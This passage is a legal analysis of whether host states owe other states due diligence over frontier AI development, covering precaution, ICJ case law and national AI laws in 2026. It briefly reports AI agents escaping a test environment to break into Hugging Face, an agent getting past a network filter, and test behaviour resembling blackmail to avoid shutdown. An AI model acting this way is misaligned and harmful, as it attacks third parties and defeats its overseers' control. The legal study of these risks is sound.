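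A sensible test would be whether officials knew enough to choose a precaution. A regulator can do little with a warning that AI might do something terrible, but if it is warned that models under test may get past the barriers around them and break into other systems, it can have someone check the barriers first. The more specific warning is enough to act on even though it describes only a class of harm and doesn't explain the mechanism. No court has stated this test, though it fits both cases. It also guards against hindsight, since after almost any disaster someone can find an old article that vaguely predicted it.

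By 2024 legislators knew enough to meet this test. As Druzin and colleagues recount, a Californian bill on frontier models would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully before they started training it. The bill's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a model acting with limited human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stop them.

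The Californian bill is the more awkward of the two for the United States because the law of state responsibility treats the organs of a federal country's constituent states as organs of the country itself. The federal government therefore could not easily claim that only California's government knew.

### What host governments knew by October 2026

Governments' statements are good evidence of what they knew. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed to cooperate, and China's representative called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed the effects of AI on cybersecurity, among other subjects. President Trump later revoked the order, but that doesn't mean the government no longer knows about the danger.

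International officials have also warned repeatedly about AI. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He said AI is too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. A speech like this puts governments on notice, but it doesn't prove that the danger is real. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review whose second edition came out in 2026, is more useful as evidence because it collects the underlying research.

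The heads of the laboratories have issued warnings too. Druzin and colleagues list Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those worried about existential risk. A host government could dismiss such remarks as a way of advertising the power of their products. It would have more difficulty dismissing system cards, such as the one for Mythos 5, in which developers report their tests of a particular model, or OpenAI's decision to place Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

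Government evaluations are stronger proof of knowledge than company documents, because a government can hardly deny having seen its own results. The published tests of Astra came from a British institute, so they show what the British government actually knew. For the United States, they support constructive knowledge, since American officials could have read them.

States would find it hardest to plead ignorance after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Next Web reported that fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved.

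A claim about the July attack would still be difficult. If OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, federal officials probably did not know about the attack while it was happening. The affected state would have to argue that those officials should have known earlier that the barriers around such tests were unreliable. A claim about a similar attack in October would be much easier, because officials responsible for AI could not credibly say they had missed the news from July. The attorneys general behaved more like Greece in 1946 than like Albania, so their demands would help the United States deny that it had concealed anything. But the demands also show that American officials knew of the danger by then.

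### When the evidence is incomplete

Constructive knowledge covers evidence that officials could have found, and precaution covers the uncertainty that remains after they have looked. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the usual statement of precaution, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle does not specify how strong the evidence of a threat must be, or which measures a state has to take.

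The 2011 opinion on seabed mining went further by making precaution part of due diligence. A state that sponsors a mining company fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2025 the ICJ quoted this passage with approval and applied it to the customary duty to prevent environmental harm, which binds states whether or not they sponsor seabed mining. Brunnée considers this a significant step. However, the Court was more cautious in its next sentence, where it wrote that precaution "guides" states, where applicable, in determining the care they owe.

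How much a claim about AI needs precaution depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm abroad | Evidence by October 2026 | Basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test and break into other systems | It has happened | Ordinary due diligence against a known danger |
| A well-resourced group uses a model to help make a biological weapon | A developer reported that its model could help such groups but had not crossed its own threshold for novel weapons | Precaution, based on plausible indications |
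| AI causes human extinction | Theoretical arguments, some worrying behaviour in tests, and divided expert opinion | Precaution, if this evidence amounts to plausible indications |

A host state can no longer say that the science on AI systems escaping from tests is unsettled. Most of the legal argument, however, is about extinction, where a claim depends almost entirely on precaution.

### The argument of Druzin, Boute and Ramsden

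Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against serious or irreversible harm.
3. The principle is a general principle of international law, and it extends beyond the environment to dangerous technologies.
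4. It obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to.
5. The expected benefits of AI do not cancel the obligation, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis is unsuited to a possible catastrophe.

They conclude that states must regulate AI and cooperate against the threat, and add that the human right to life requires the same.

They support the first premise by arguing that people might be unable to switch off a very capable system, and that the system might pursue its instructions in ways its developers never intended. They accept that AI may stop improving before it becomes so capable, and they note that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. But a probability above zero is not enough, because almost any imaginable disaster has one. The second premise requires a threat that is plausible as well as possible.

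The third premise is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that lets countries provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence is insufficient. They also argue that protecting people has always been an aim of environmental law, citing the Rio Declaration, which puts human beings "at the centre of concerns". But a treaty that adopts precaution for chemicals is poor evidence that states already had to apply it to everything else. And if protecting people were enough to extend the principle, it would cover every serious danger to human life, which few governments would accept.

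The fourth premise has more support. The Rio text uses "shall", and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2016 that legislators had to act once they learned of serious scientific information about possible health risks from a relatively new product. Other authorities permit precaution but do not require it. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body said that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That protects a government from some trade complaints if it wants to regulate AI, but it would not help Kenya complain about a government that had done nothing. The ICJ's climate opinion strengthens the fourth premise for environmental harm but does not affect the third.

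The fifth premise matters most to critics who think that regulation would cost too much.

### Divided experts and the missing consensus body

Druzin and colleagues rely on two surveys from 2022 for the state of expert opinion. One is the survey in which over a third of researchers feared a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. They report that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher. But they also cite the other survey for that figure, which the research group AI Impacts conducted with a different set of researchers, so it is unclear whose estimate it is. Both surveys were finished before ChatGPT appeared. They show that the worry was common among specialists even then, but they are weak evidence of what specialists think in 2026.

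The sceptics they quote are mostly lawyers and policy analysts. John McGinnis, a law professor, wrote in 2022 that AI's benefits were certain while there was "no consensus that we face existential risks". Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, warned in 2019 that precaution would slow growth because of "exaggerated fears". The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said that the Californian bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines getting out of control. That last remark now looks dated, because hundreds of agents did escape their developer's control for a time in the July attack. The attack does not refute McGinnis, because breaking into a company's systems falls far short of causing human extinction.

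Courts had a much easier task with the climate. Since 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed the research, and it states its findings with labels such as "high confidence". The ICJ treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and called the risk to the climate "indisputably established". The judges could defer to the IPCC instead of choosing between rival experts. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the opinion as a smooth synthesis of science and law.

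No body has that standing on AI. According to The Next Web, a UN scientific panel published only a preliminary report in July 2026, which found that AI's capabilities were outpacing the understanding needed to govern them. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent, but governments do not approve its conclusions as they do the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. A court deciding an AI case would have to hear experts from both sides and judge for itself whether the signs of danger were plausible.

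Because of this difference, the climate science of 2025 is a poor comparison for AI, and host states will say that the whole comparison with climate change fails. The early 1990s are a better match, because governments adopted precaution in the UN climate convention while the evidence was much less settled. Robert van Lierop, the ambassador of Vanuatu, said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when he explained during those negotiations why small islands could not wait for conclusive proof.

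Governments are also partly responsible for the lack of an AI equivalent of the IPCC. If due diligence requires them to pursue scientific information, they can't refuse to fund or share research and then cite the resulting ignorance as a reason to wait. This argument is weaker where no feasible research would settle the question. For example, nobody can run an experiment to see whether a future system would cause extinction.

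### Whether precaution cuts both ways

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2005 that precaution "threatens to be paralyzing" because every option carries some risk. If a government holds back a powerful model because it might be dangerous, patients may die of diseases the model could have helped cure. A strict rule against uncertain harm would forbid both releasing the model and delaying it. McGinnis adds that regulators should wait until they know more.

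One reply is that a delay, unlike extinction, can usually be reversed. If a careful government releases a useful model a year late, most of the benefits still arrive. But the deaths that year of patients it could have saved are also irreversible, so the argument is convincing for extinction and much less so for a risk such as more computer fraud.

Druzin and colleagues show that Sunstein himself accepts precaution where people face a potential catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and thinks it justifies a large margin of safety, if regulators achieve it in the least costly way. Critics of AI regulation who cite him therefore need to explain why AI is not such a case. McGinnis's advice to wait for more knowledge makes sense only if that knowledge is likely to arrive before the harm.

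### Tiny probabilities of extinction

Eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 8,000 lives. If ten trillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to an expected loss of 10,000 future lives. Anyone could make the expected loss large enough to justify any restriction by assuming more future people. A government could then invoke an absurd story about a rival's AI programme and claim that the law required the rival to stop.

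The phrase "plausible indications" prevents this if courts take it seriously, because it requires evidence of a danger, not just a probability above zero. Someone who says that the next chatbot will provoke an alien invasion has no evidence, however great the predicted harm. The claim that AI could cause human extinction has more support. Many people who build the systems worry about it, agents have escaped from a test, and The Next Web notes that published evaluations from more than one laboratory describe behaviour resembling blackmail. The escape and the evaluations show that models sometimes act against their developers' wishes. Together, this evidence is probably enough to make the risk plausible, although it doesn't show that a model could kill everyone, and nobody can say how large the risk is.

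Proportionality is a second limit. The international lawyer Arie Trouwborst, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, says states must take "effective and proportional action" once there are reasonable grounds for concern. On that view, weak evidence can justify inexpensive precautions, such as checking the barriers around a test, but a government would have to stop a company's work altogether only if the evidence were stronger.

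Druzin and colleagues sometimes go beyond this limit. They suggest that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand the potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understands any frontier model, so this would amount to a ban on all of them.

Druzin and colleagues would also like developers to prove that their products are safe, because developers hold most of the information. Judge Weeramantry made a similar argument about French nuclear tests in a 1995 dissent. But Druzin and colleagues admit that this reading lacks sufficient international support, and in Pulp Mills the ICJ held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Foster wonders whether the climate opinion marks the start of a change, since the Court said that a state must show that its policies comply with custom if it is outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate with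 their parties. No comparable treaties exist for frontier AI, so this reasoning is of little use to an affected state. The state would do better to rely on the freedom to draw inferences that Corfu Channel already allows.

### Whether precaution is binding

International tribunals have been slow to call precaution customary law. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber saw only a trend towards treating it as customary law. Trouwborst believes that precaution obliges states to act, but that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The ICJ's 2025 opinion lists precaution among the "guiding principles" that help to interpret other rules.

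For environmental harm, it may hardly matter whether precaution is a separate rule of customary law. If precaution is an integral part of due diligence, as the Court agreed, a state that ignores plausible signs of danger breaches the duty to prevent harm. An affected state could make the same argument about AI if it first showed that this duty extends to AI.

The affected state would have more trouble if its claim depended on Corfu Channel, as claims about misuse and non-environmental harm may, because the duty in that case covers only what a state "knowingly" allows. A government that has seen only disputed signs of a danger does not obviously know of it. The affected state could answer that the government knew of the risk, which was enough in the Genocide case for the duty to prevent genocide to arise. But that risk had to be serious, which is a higher standard than "plausible indications".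 By October 2026 a host government could be said to know of a serious risk that agents will escape from tests, but it would be much harder to say that it knew of a serious risk of extinction.

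## How much care a host state must take

An official who knows that the barriers around AI tests sometimes fail could write to the developers, send inspectors, or forbid such tests until better barriers exist. No court has said which of these would be enough, but courts have described in general terms what a careful government does and which circumstances oblige it to do more.

### How the standard developed

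In Pulp Mills, the ICJ held that a careful state must adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance", and supervise public and private operators, for instance by monitoring their activities. The Court was interpreting a river treaty, but in its 2025 climate opinion it relied on the same passage to explain the customary duty. A state can therefore fall short of that duty by failing to enforce an excellent statute. The United States could do so if Congress required developers to test their models but nobody checked that they had.

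Under the 2011 opinion on seabed mining, riskier activities call for more care, and measures that were once careful enough may no longer be enough when people know more. The chamber noted that prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it. Similarly, a government could reasonably leave a developer of translation software alone while supervising one that trains agents to find flaws in computer systems. In 2024 a regulator might have accepted an ordinary network filter around a test of AI agents, but the same choice would be hard to defend after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

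In 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the due diligence standard for greenhouse gas emissions stringent. It held that judges must determine objectively which measures are necessary, so a state cannot meet the standard simply by declaring its own policy sufficient. The tribunal also expected states to have a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. According to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, the tribunal considered due diligence particularly relevant where private persons carry out most of the activity. Private persons also carry out most frontier AI development.

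In 2025 the ICJ called the standard of care for protecting the climate "stringent", and an affected state would want the same standard applied to AI. The Court's reasons apply only partly to AI. It described the risk to the climate as indisputably established, universal and urgent, and experts do not agree that the risk of extinction from AI is any of these. But the Court also wrote that more probable or more serious harm always demands more care. Agents have already escaped from tests, and more capable agents could do more damage. A demanding standard is therefore easy to justify for the barriers that contain agents during tests, but much harder to justify for everything an AI company does.

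### The seven factors of 2025

The climate opinion lists seven factors that help determine what due diligence requires. The Court wrote the list for environmental harm, so applying it to AI assumes that the duty extends to AI.

1. The state must take appropriate measures, meaning laws and procedures that bind private companies as well as public bodies, with effective monitoring and enforcement. For AI, officials would need a legal basis for supervising developers and enough staff to use it.
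2. It must seek scientific and technological information, and it should use readily available technology that reduces the risk. If there is an affordable and well-tested way to isolate agents, a government should expect developers to use it. Cost can affect what is reasonable.
3. It must take account of current international rules and standards, including non-binding ones and recommended technical practices. Governments and companies have agreed on several texts about AI safety, but few of them are precise.
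4. Its capabilities affect how much it must do. The United States can hire specialists and pay for large-scale tests that most countries could not afford.
5. It must take precautions against plausible dangers even when the science is uncertain.
6. It must assess risks before an activity goes ahead.
7. It must sometimes notify and consult the states in danger.

The Court did not give these factors weights, and it admitted that applying them to a particular case may be complex. But it said courts should decide objectively whether and how each one applies.

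### Neither success nor zero risk

Pulp Mills requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal". The ICJ's 2007 Genocide judgment, which the climate opinion quotes, supports reading this as all the means reasonably available to the state, rather than everything physically possible. The US government, for example, would not have to station an inspector beside every engineer at OpenAI, even though it could. A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm as far as possible, but it does not have to succeed.

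Suppose American regulators required a developer to test its barriers, independent experts found them sound, and an agent then escaped through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have discovered. The agent did $300 million of damage in Kenya. The United States would not have breached the no-harm rule, and Kenya would have to seek compensation elsewhere. Under strict liability, the United States would owe the $300 million however careful it had been.

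Strict liability exists in international law mostly because states agreed to it for particular activities. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for the damage the object causes on the ground. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada based its claim partly on that convention, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. States would have had little need to write such a clause if customary law already made them liable without fault for every hazardous activity.

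Other evidence counts against strict liability as the customary standard. The ICJ has repeatedly described prevention as a duty of conduct. When the International Law Commission returned to compensation in 2006, it recommended liability without proof of fault, but placed it mainly on the operator rather than the state. The indemnity in Trail Smelter is the exception, but that tribunal was setting up a regime for one plant under a special agreement.

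There is still a good policy argument for strict liability. The host country gets the jobs and tax revenue from AI development, while foreigners bear part of the risk and can rarely see the evidence that would prove carelessness. A state could address this without accepting liability itself, by making developers carry insurance and letting foreign victims sue them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes two unenacted American bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers or operators.

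### What a diligent host would have in place

No treaty or judgment lists what a state must do about frontier AI. The six measures below are inferred from the cases and the seven factors, some more directly than others.

A government needs legal authority to obtain information from developers, because it cannot assess a risk when the company holds all the records. To enforce its rules, it also needs trained staff and penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The information and enforcement requirements both follow almost directly from the *Pulp Mills* judgment.

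A requirement to report incidents is nearly as easy to derive, since monitoring achieves little if officials learn about a breach from the news. Security rules would cover isolating agents under test and protecting a model's parameters from theft, and they follow from the duty to use available technology against a known danger.

Independent testing has less direct support in the cases. Developers have a commercial interest in finding their models safe, so a state that relies entirely on their own results has not really supervised them, though a government could argue that reading those results is enough monitoring. Support for outside testing is also growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that 21 countries and the European Commission asked in September for mandatory testing before release and for outside experts to have enough access to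 judge the risks.

Courts have never discussed a power to stop a training run, but under Article 6 of the Prevention Articles, a state should end an authorisation where necessary if the operator breaks its terms. Ending it is useful only if the state can make the operator stop. Another reason to have this power in advance is that an AI agent can attack hundreds of computers in a day, while a legislature needs months to pass a law.

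### The law in late 2026

The table compares these measures with the law as of early December 2026. Most of the binding entries come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act, and China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services. "None specific" means that no statute written for frontier AI provides for the measure, though more general powers may exist.

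| Measure | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from developers | California requires large developers to publish safety plans; New York: from 2027 | The Commission can demand it | By agreement with companies | Regulators can inspect services offered to the public |
| Independent testing | Voluntary promise of outside auditors | Developers must test; the Commission can run its own evaluations | The AI Security Institute tests by agreement | Security assessment before many public launches |
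| Security rules | California makes large developers publish and follow their own | Mandatory for the most capable models | None specific | General cybersecurity law |
| Power to stop a run | None specific; bills would create one | The Commission can take a model off the market | None specific | Regulators can suspend public services |
| Incident reporting | California: 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger; New York: from 2027 | Mandatory for serious incidents | Voluntary | Mandatory for major cyber incidents |
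| Penalties | California: up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specific | Fines and suspension of services |

A government's own AI law can be evidence of diligence, but it does not show that the government believed international law required it. Such laws are more useful to an affected state as proof of what is feasible. If the European Commission can demand safety information from OpenAI, the US government could hardly claim that it has no practical way to do the same.

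### The United States

The federal government's main measure is the White House Accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

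California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws. If these are good enough, they could count as due diligence by the United States, because a country may choose which level of government takes the precautions. California's law is especially relevant because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. But it gives officials no express power to halt a dangerous training run, and a fine of $1 million is tiny for companies of that size. New York's act does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

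The federal government has also tried to limit such laws. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it then died in the Senate.

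Opposing a state law is not in itself careless, because one strong federal law could protect other countries better than fifty different ones. The industry makes a version of this argument. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, wants a single national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the argument fails if the federal government removes the states' safeguards without replacing them. As of December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law.

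Several bills would come closer to the six measures. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

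The November elections have improved the prospects for such bills, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. President Trump could still veto a bill. An unpassed bill shows that Congress knows what it could do. That is a reason to expect more of the United States, but it is not evidence that the country has taken care.

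### Europe, Britain and China

On paper, the EU comes closest to the six measures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. If they are right, the EU has adopted rules it cannot yet fully enforce, which is one of the failures the court warned about in Pulp Mills.

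The EU's powers also apply mainly to models on the European market. Taking a model off sale would not stop a training run, and the Commission has little power over a model that a company in Virginia keeps for its own use. France and Germany, which host smaller developers, could need national powers to cover training and internal use.

Britain has almost the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute can run demanding tests, as it did on Astra, but depends on companies' cooperation. The government's September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill, and the same month a parliamentary committee called for one (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Even without a statute, a capable institute may exercise more vigilance than a regulator that never uses its wide powers. But if a developer refused the institute access, the government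 would have no AI law under which to compel it.

China has strong regulators, but their rules mainly protect people in China. The 2023 interim measures cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and development that does not reach that public. A Chinese laboratory's internal tests, or a model it offers only to foreign customers, could therefore fall outside the measures. The no-harm rule protects people in other states, so China would have to show that it supervises such work under other laws.

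### Whether there is a standard to measure care against

A host state can object that nobody has agreed on how to test a frontier model or how strong its safeguards must be. It could argue that a judge who found its regulator careless would therefore be inventing a technical rule and applying it retroactively.

The international texts of 2026 partly confirm this. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the September call from 21 countries is not binding and does not say which capabilities should trigger intervention. On 9 November, nine countries and nine companies signed a more detailed text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The countries included Britain, France and Japan, none of which had joined the September call. The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating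 models, supported by common technical standards, which implies they did not think an adequate framework existed.

The United States and China signed neither text. An affected state could cite the climate opinion, in which the ICJ said that non-binding norms and recommended technical practices may inform due diligence. But holding the two governments to this standard would be hard to justify, because they declined to endorse it and its supporters have not finished writing it. Even the supporters want some freedom in how they apply it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

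The objection is convincing for close calls but much less so for obvious failures. Judges would struggle to say whether a government should have demanded ten days of testing or thirty, but they need no technical standard to see that officials knew about a dangerous test and never asked whether anyone had checked the barriers. A developer's own published rules can also serve as a minimum. If OpenAI promises certain safeguards for models at its Critical level, a government can at least make sure the company keeps that promise. California does something similar by penalising large developers that break their own safety frameworks.

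The objection may also weaken soon. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, as UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports, and the British prime minister wants to use his country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to advance international standards. The ICJ has said since a 1997 case that states must give proper weight to new environmental standards, even when continuing activities they began earlier. If the same approach applied to AI, a host state could not exempt a model merely because its training began before governments agreed on a standard.

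### Whether voluntary measures are enough

Due diligence does not prescribe one form of regulation, so a government may argue that it can leave safety to the developers. They understand their models better than officials do and can change their practices faster than a legislature can change the law. When an agent got past a network filter in September, OpenAI itself stopped the training run. If a company already takes every sensible precaution, a statute requiring them might add nothing.

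The Paris Declaration shows how much companies are willing to promise. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft according to Government.nl, agreed to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

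Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, doubts that this will work. He agrees with the declaration's content but says that voluntary standards have already failed and that someone has to follow up on them (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). That is one expert's judgement, and some voluntary arrangements, such as Britain's tests of Astra, have produced useful results.

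A stronger reply is that a voluntary system cannot constrain a company that declines to take part. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign in Paris. Both joined the White House Accord, but they could withdraw from it. The climate opinion also supports backing voluntary commitments with law, since the Court asked for legislation and an enforcement mechanism as well as good conduct by operators. It added, when discussing the separate duty to cooperate on the climate, that states may not present their efforts as "an entirely voluntary contribution" that nobody can scrutinise.

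Voluntary measures can therefore count in a government's favour only if officials check that companies keep to them and can step in when they do not. On that test, the White House Accord alone would probably not be enough for the United States, which has the resources to do more and hosts many of the companies that create the risk.

### Poorer host states

A country can host frontier AI without having an AI industry, because companies can rent computing power abroad. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers use restricted chips in overseas data centres. The country where a data centre is located may have no official who could evaluate a frontier model.

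The ICJ quoted the International Law Commission's view that a wealthy state with highly developed institutions must take more care than one less well placed. The Court also refused to sort countries into just two groups, developed and developing, because the standard depends on each state's actual circumstances. A small but rich country that spends billions on data centres could not cite a lack of money as its reason for employing nobody to inspect them.

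A lack of resources does not excuse a state entirely. The Court said that it cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and the Commission expects every government to show at least a minimum of vigilance. Even without a laboratory, a poorer host could ask who is renting the computers and why, require the operator to report incidents, and keep the right to order a shutdown. It could seek help from abroad with the technical work. According to the Government.nl text of the Paris Declaration, which Sierra Leone signed, existing networks can make evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions.

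Lowering the standard too far could draw risky activities to the states with the lightest rules. In 2011 the seabed chamber worried that mining companies would set up in such states, which it called sponsoring states "of convenience", and it held that developing states generally have the same duties as developed ones. AI developers could move a risky training run more easily than a miner can move a ship, since they need only rent computers elsewhere. The chamber was interpreting a treaty regime that required equal treatment, so its answer does not transfer directly to customary law. But a government that chooses to attract such runs by advertising its lack of supervision could not fairly blame the result on its limited means.

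## Assessing risk, warning other states and consulting them

Two of the seven factors in the ICJ's climate opinion are procedural. A careful state assesses risks before an activity goes ahead, and it sometimes has to notify and consult the states that could be harmed. A court could apply these duties to AI more easily than the general standard of care, because it can begin by asking whether officials assessed a training run's risks before allowing it.

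### Three steps in customary law

The International Court of Justice (2015) set out the order of the steps in its judgment on the San Juan River:

1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm across the border. A short preliminary assessment is one way to do this.
2. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out a full environmental impact assessment.
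3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

Nicaragua's dredging posed no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua did not have to notify Costa Rica of it. Costa Rica's road did pose such a risk, but the judges declined to consider whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had never assessed the road's environmental impact. A state that skips the assessment could therefore argue that its duty to notify and consult other states never arose.

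Customary law sets few requirements for what an assessment must contain. In Pulp Mills, Uruguay argued that states need not assess remote or purely speculative risks. The Court replied that general international law does not specify the scope or content of an assessment, according to extracts in the United Nations' *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2013). Each state decides these for itself, but it must take account of the project's size and likely effects.

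In its climate opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice describes the impact assessment as one form of a more general duty on states to assess risks to the environment, and says that an assessment should suit the particular risk. This flexibility would help if the duty covered AI, because a model needs a different kind of assessment from a pulp mill. But the duty concerns risks to the environment. If a model might disable hospitals in another state, that state would have to rely on the Prevention Articles, which also cover harm to people and property, or argue that due diligence of any kind requires assessing the danger.

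### When a state must give notice

The Silala is a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. Chile complained that Bolivia had refused to give it information about projects near the water, including a fish farm, a bottling plant, a military post and ten small houses. Chile relied on two articles of a 1997 UN convention on shared rivers, and said those articles reflected customary international law.

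Chile read Article 11 of that convention as a duty to share information about any planned measure that might affect the river, even for the better. The Court found no state practice or *opinio juris* to support such a custom. *Preliminary reflections on the ICJ decision* (2022) notes that the Court had not ruled on this point before. Chile also argued that Article 12 requires a state to give notice of anything that may have a "significant adverse effect", which the International Law Commission had intended as a lower threshold than significant harm. In *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022), the International Court of Justice held that custom is no stricter than its earlier cases, and that a state must notify and consult the other state about any planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm to it.

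The Court found that Bolivia had not breached this duty. Most of the projects never went ahead, nobody had lived in the houses, and Chile did not claim that any of the measures could harm it. The Court still invited the two countries to keep consulting each other.

Under this judgment, Kenya could demand notice of a large training run in California only if it could point to a risk of significant harm. Bolivia had argued that a state owes notice only after an impact assessment has confirmed the risk, but the Court left that condition out of its conclusion. That wording helps Kenya, because a government that skipped the assessment would still owe notice if the risk existed. The point is not fully settled, because the Court also quoted the 2015 sequence with approval.

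### What the Prevention Articles add

The Prevention Articles contain a more detailed procedure, but courts have endorsed only parts of it.

| Duty of the state of origin | Article | Support in ICJ decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Base any authorisation on an assessment of harm abroad | 7 | Custom for environmental risks |
| Notify the states in danger and send them the assessment and data | 8 | Notice is custom; no general rule on what to send |
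| Wait up to six months for their reply before authorising | 8 | No clear ruling |
| Consult them on preventive measures | 9 | Custom, where needed to choose the measures |
| Answer a state that asks why it received no notice | 11 | No clear ruling |
| Exchange relevant information while the activity continues | 12 | Partial: the Court requires monitoring where necessary |
| Inform the public at risk and ask for its views | 13 | No clear ruling |
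| Prepare for emergencies | 16 | No clear ruling |
| Warn of an emergency without delay | 17 | Corfu Channel supports a duty to warn |

Article 14 lets a state withhold certain secrets, and no ICJ ruling has settled whether custom contains the same exception.

States have seldom relied on the Articles in litigation. In 2013 the United Nations found only five international decisions in which anyone had invoked them. The few governments that answered its request for examples typically said they knew of no case in which they had relied on the Articles.

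The drafters also disagreed about whether missing a procedural step should have legal consequences. Pemmaraju recounts that Quentin-Baxter's outline gave other states no right to bring a claim for a procedural failure. His successor, Julio Barbosa, would have allowed a claim only if harm followed. The 2015 judgment went further than either proposal, since the Court found Costa Rica in breach without proof of significant harm.

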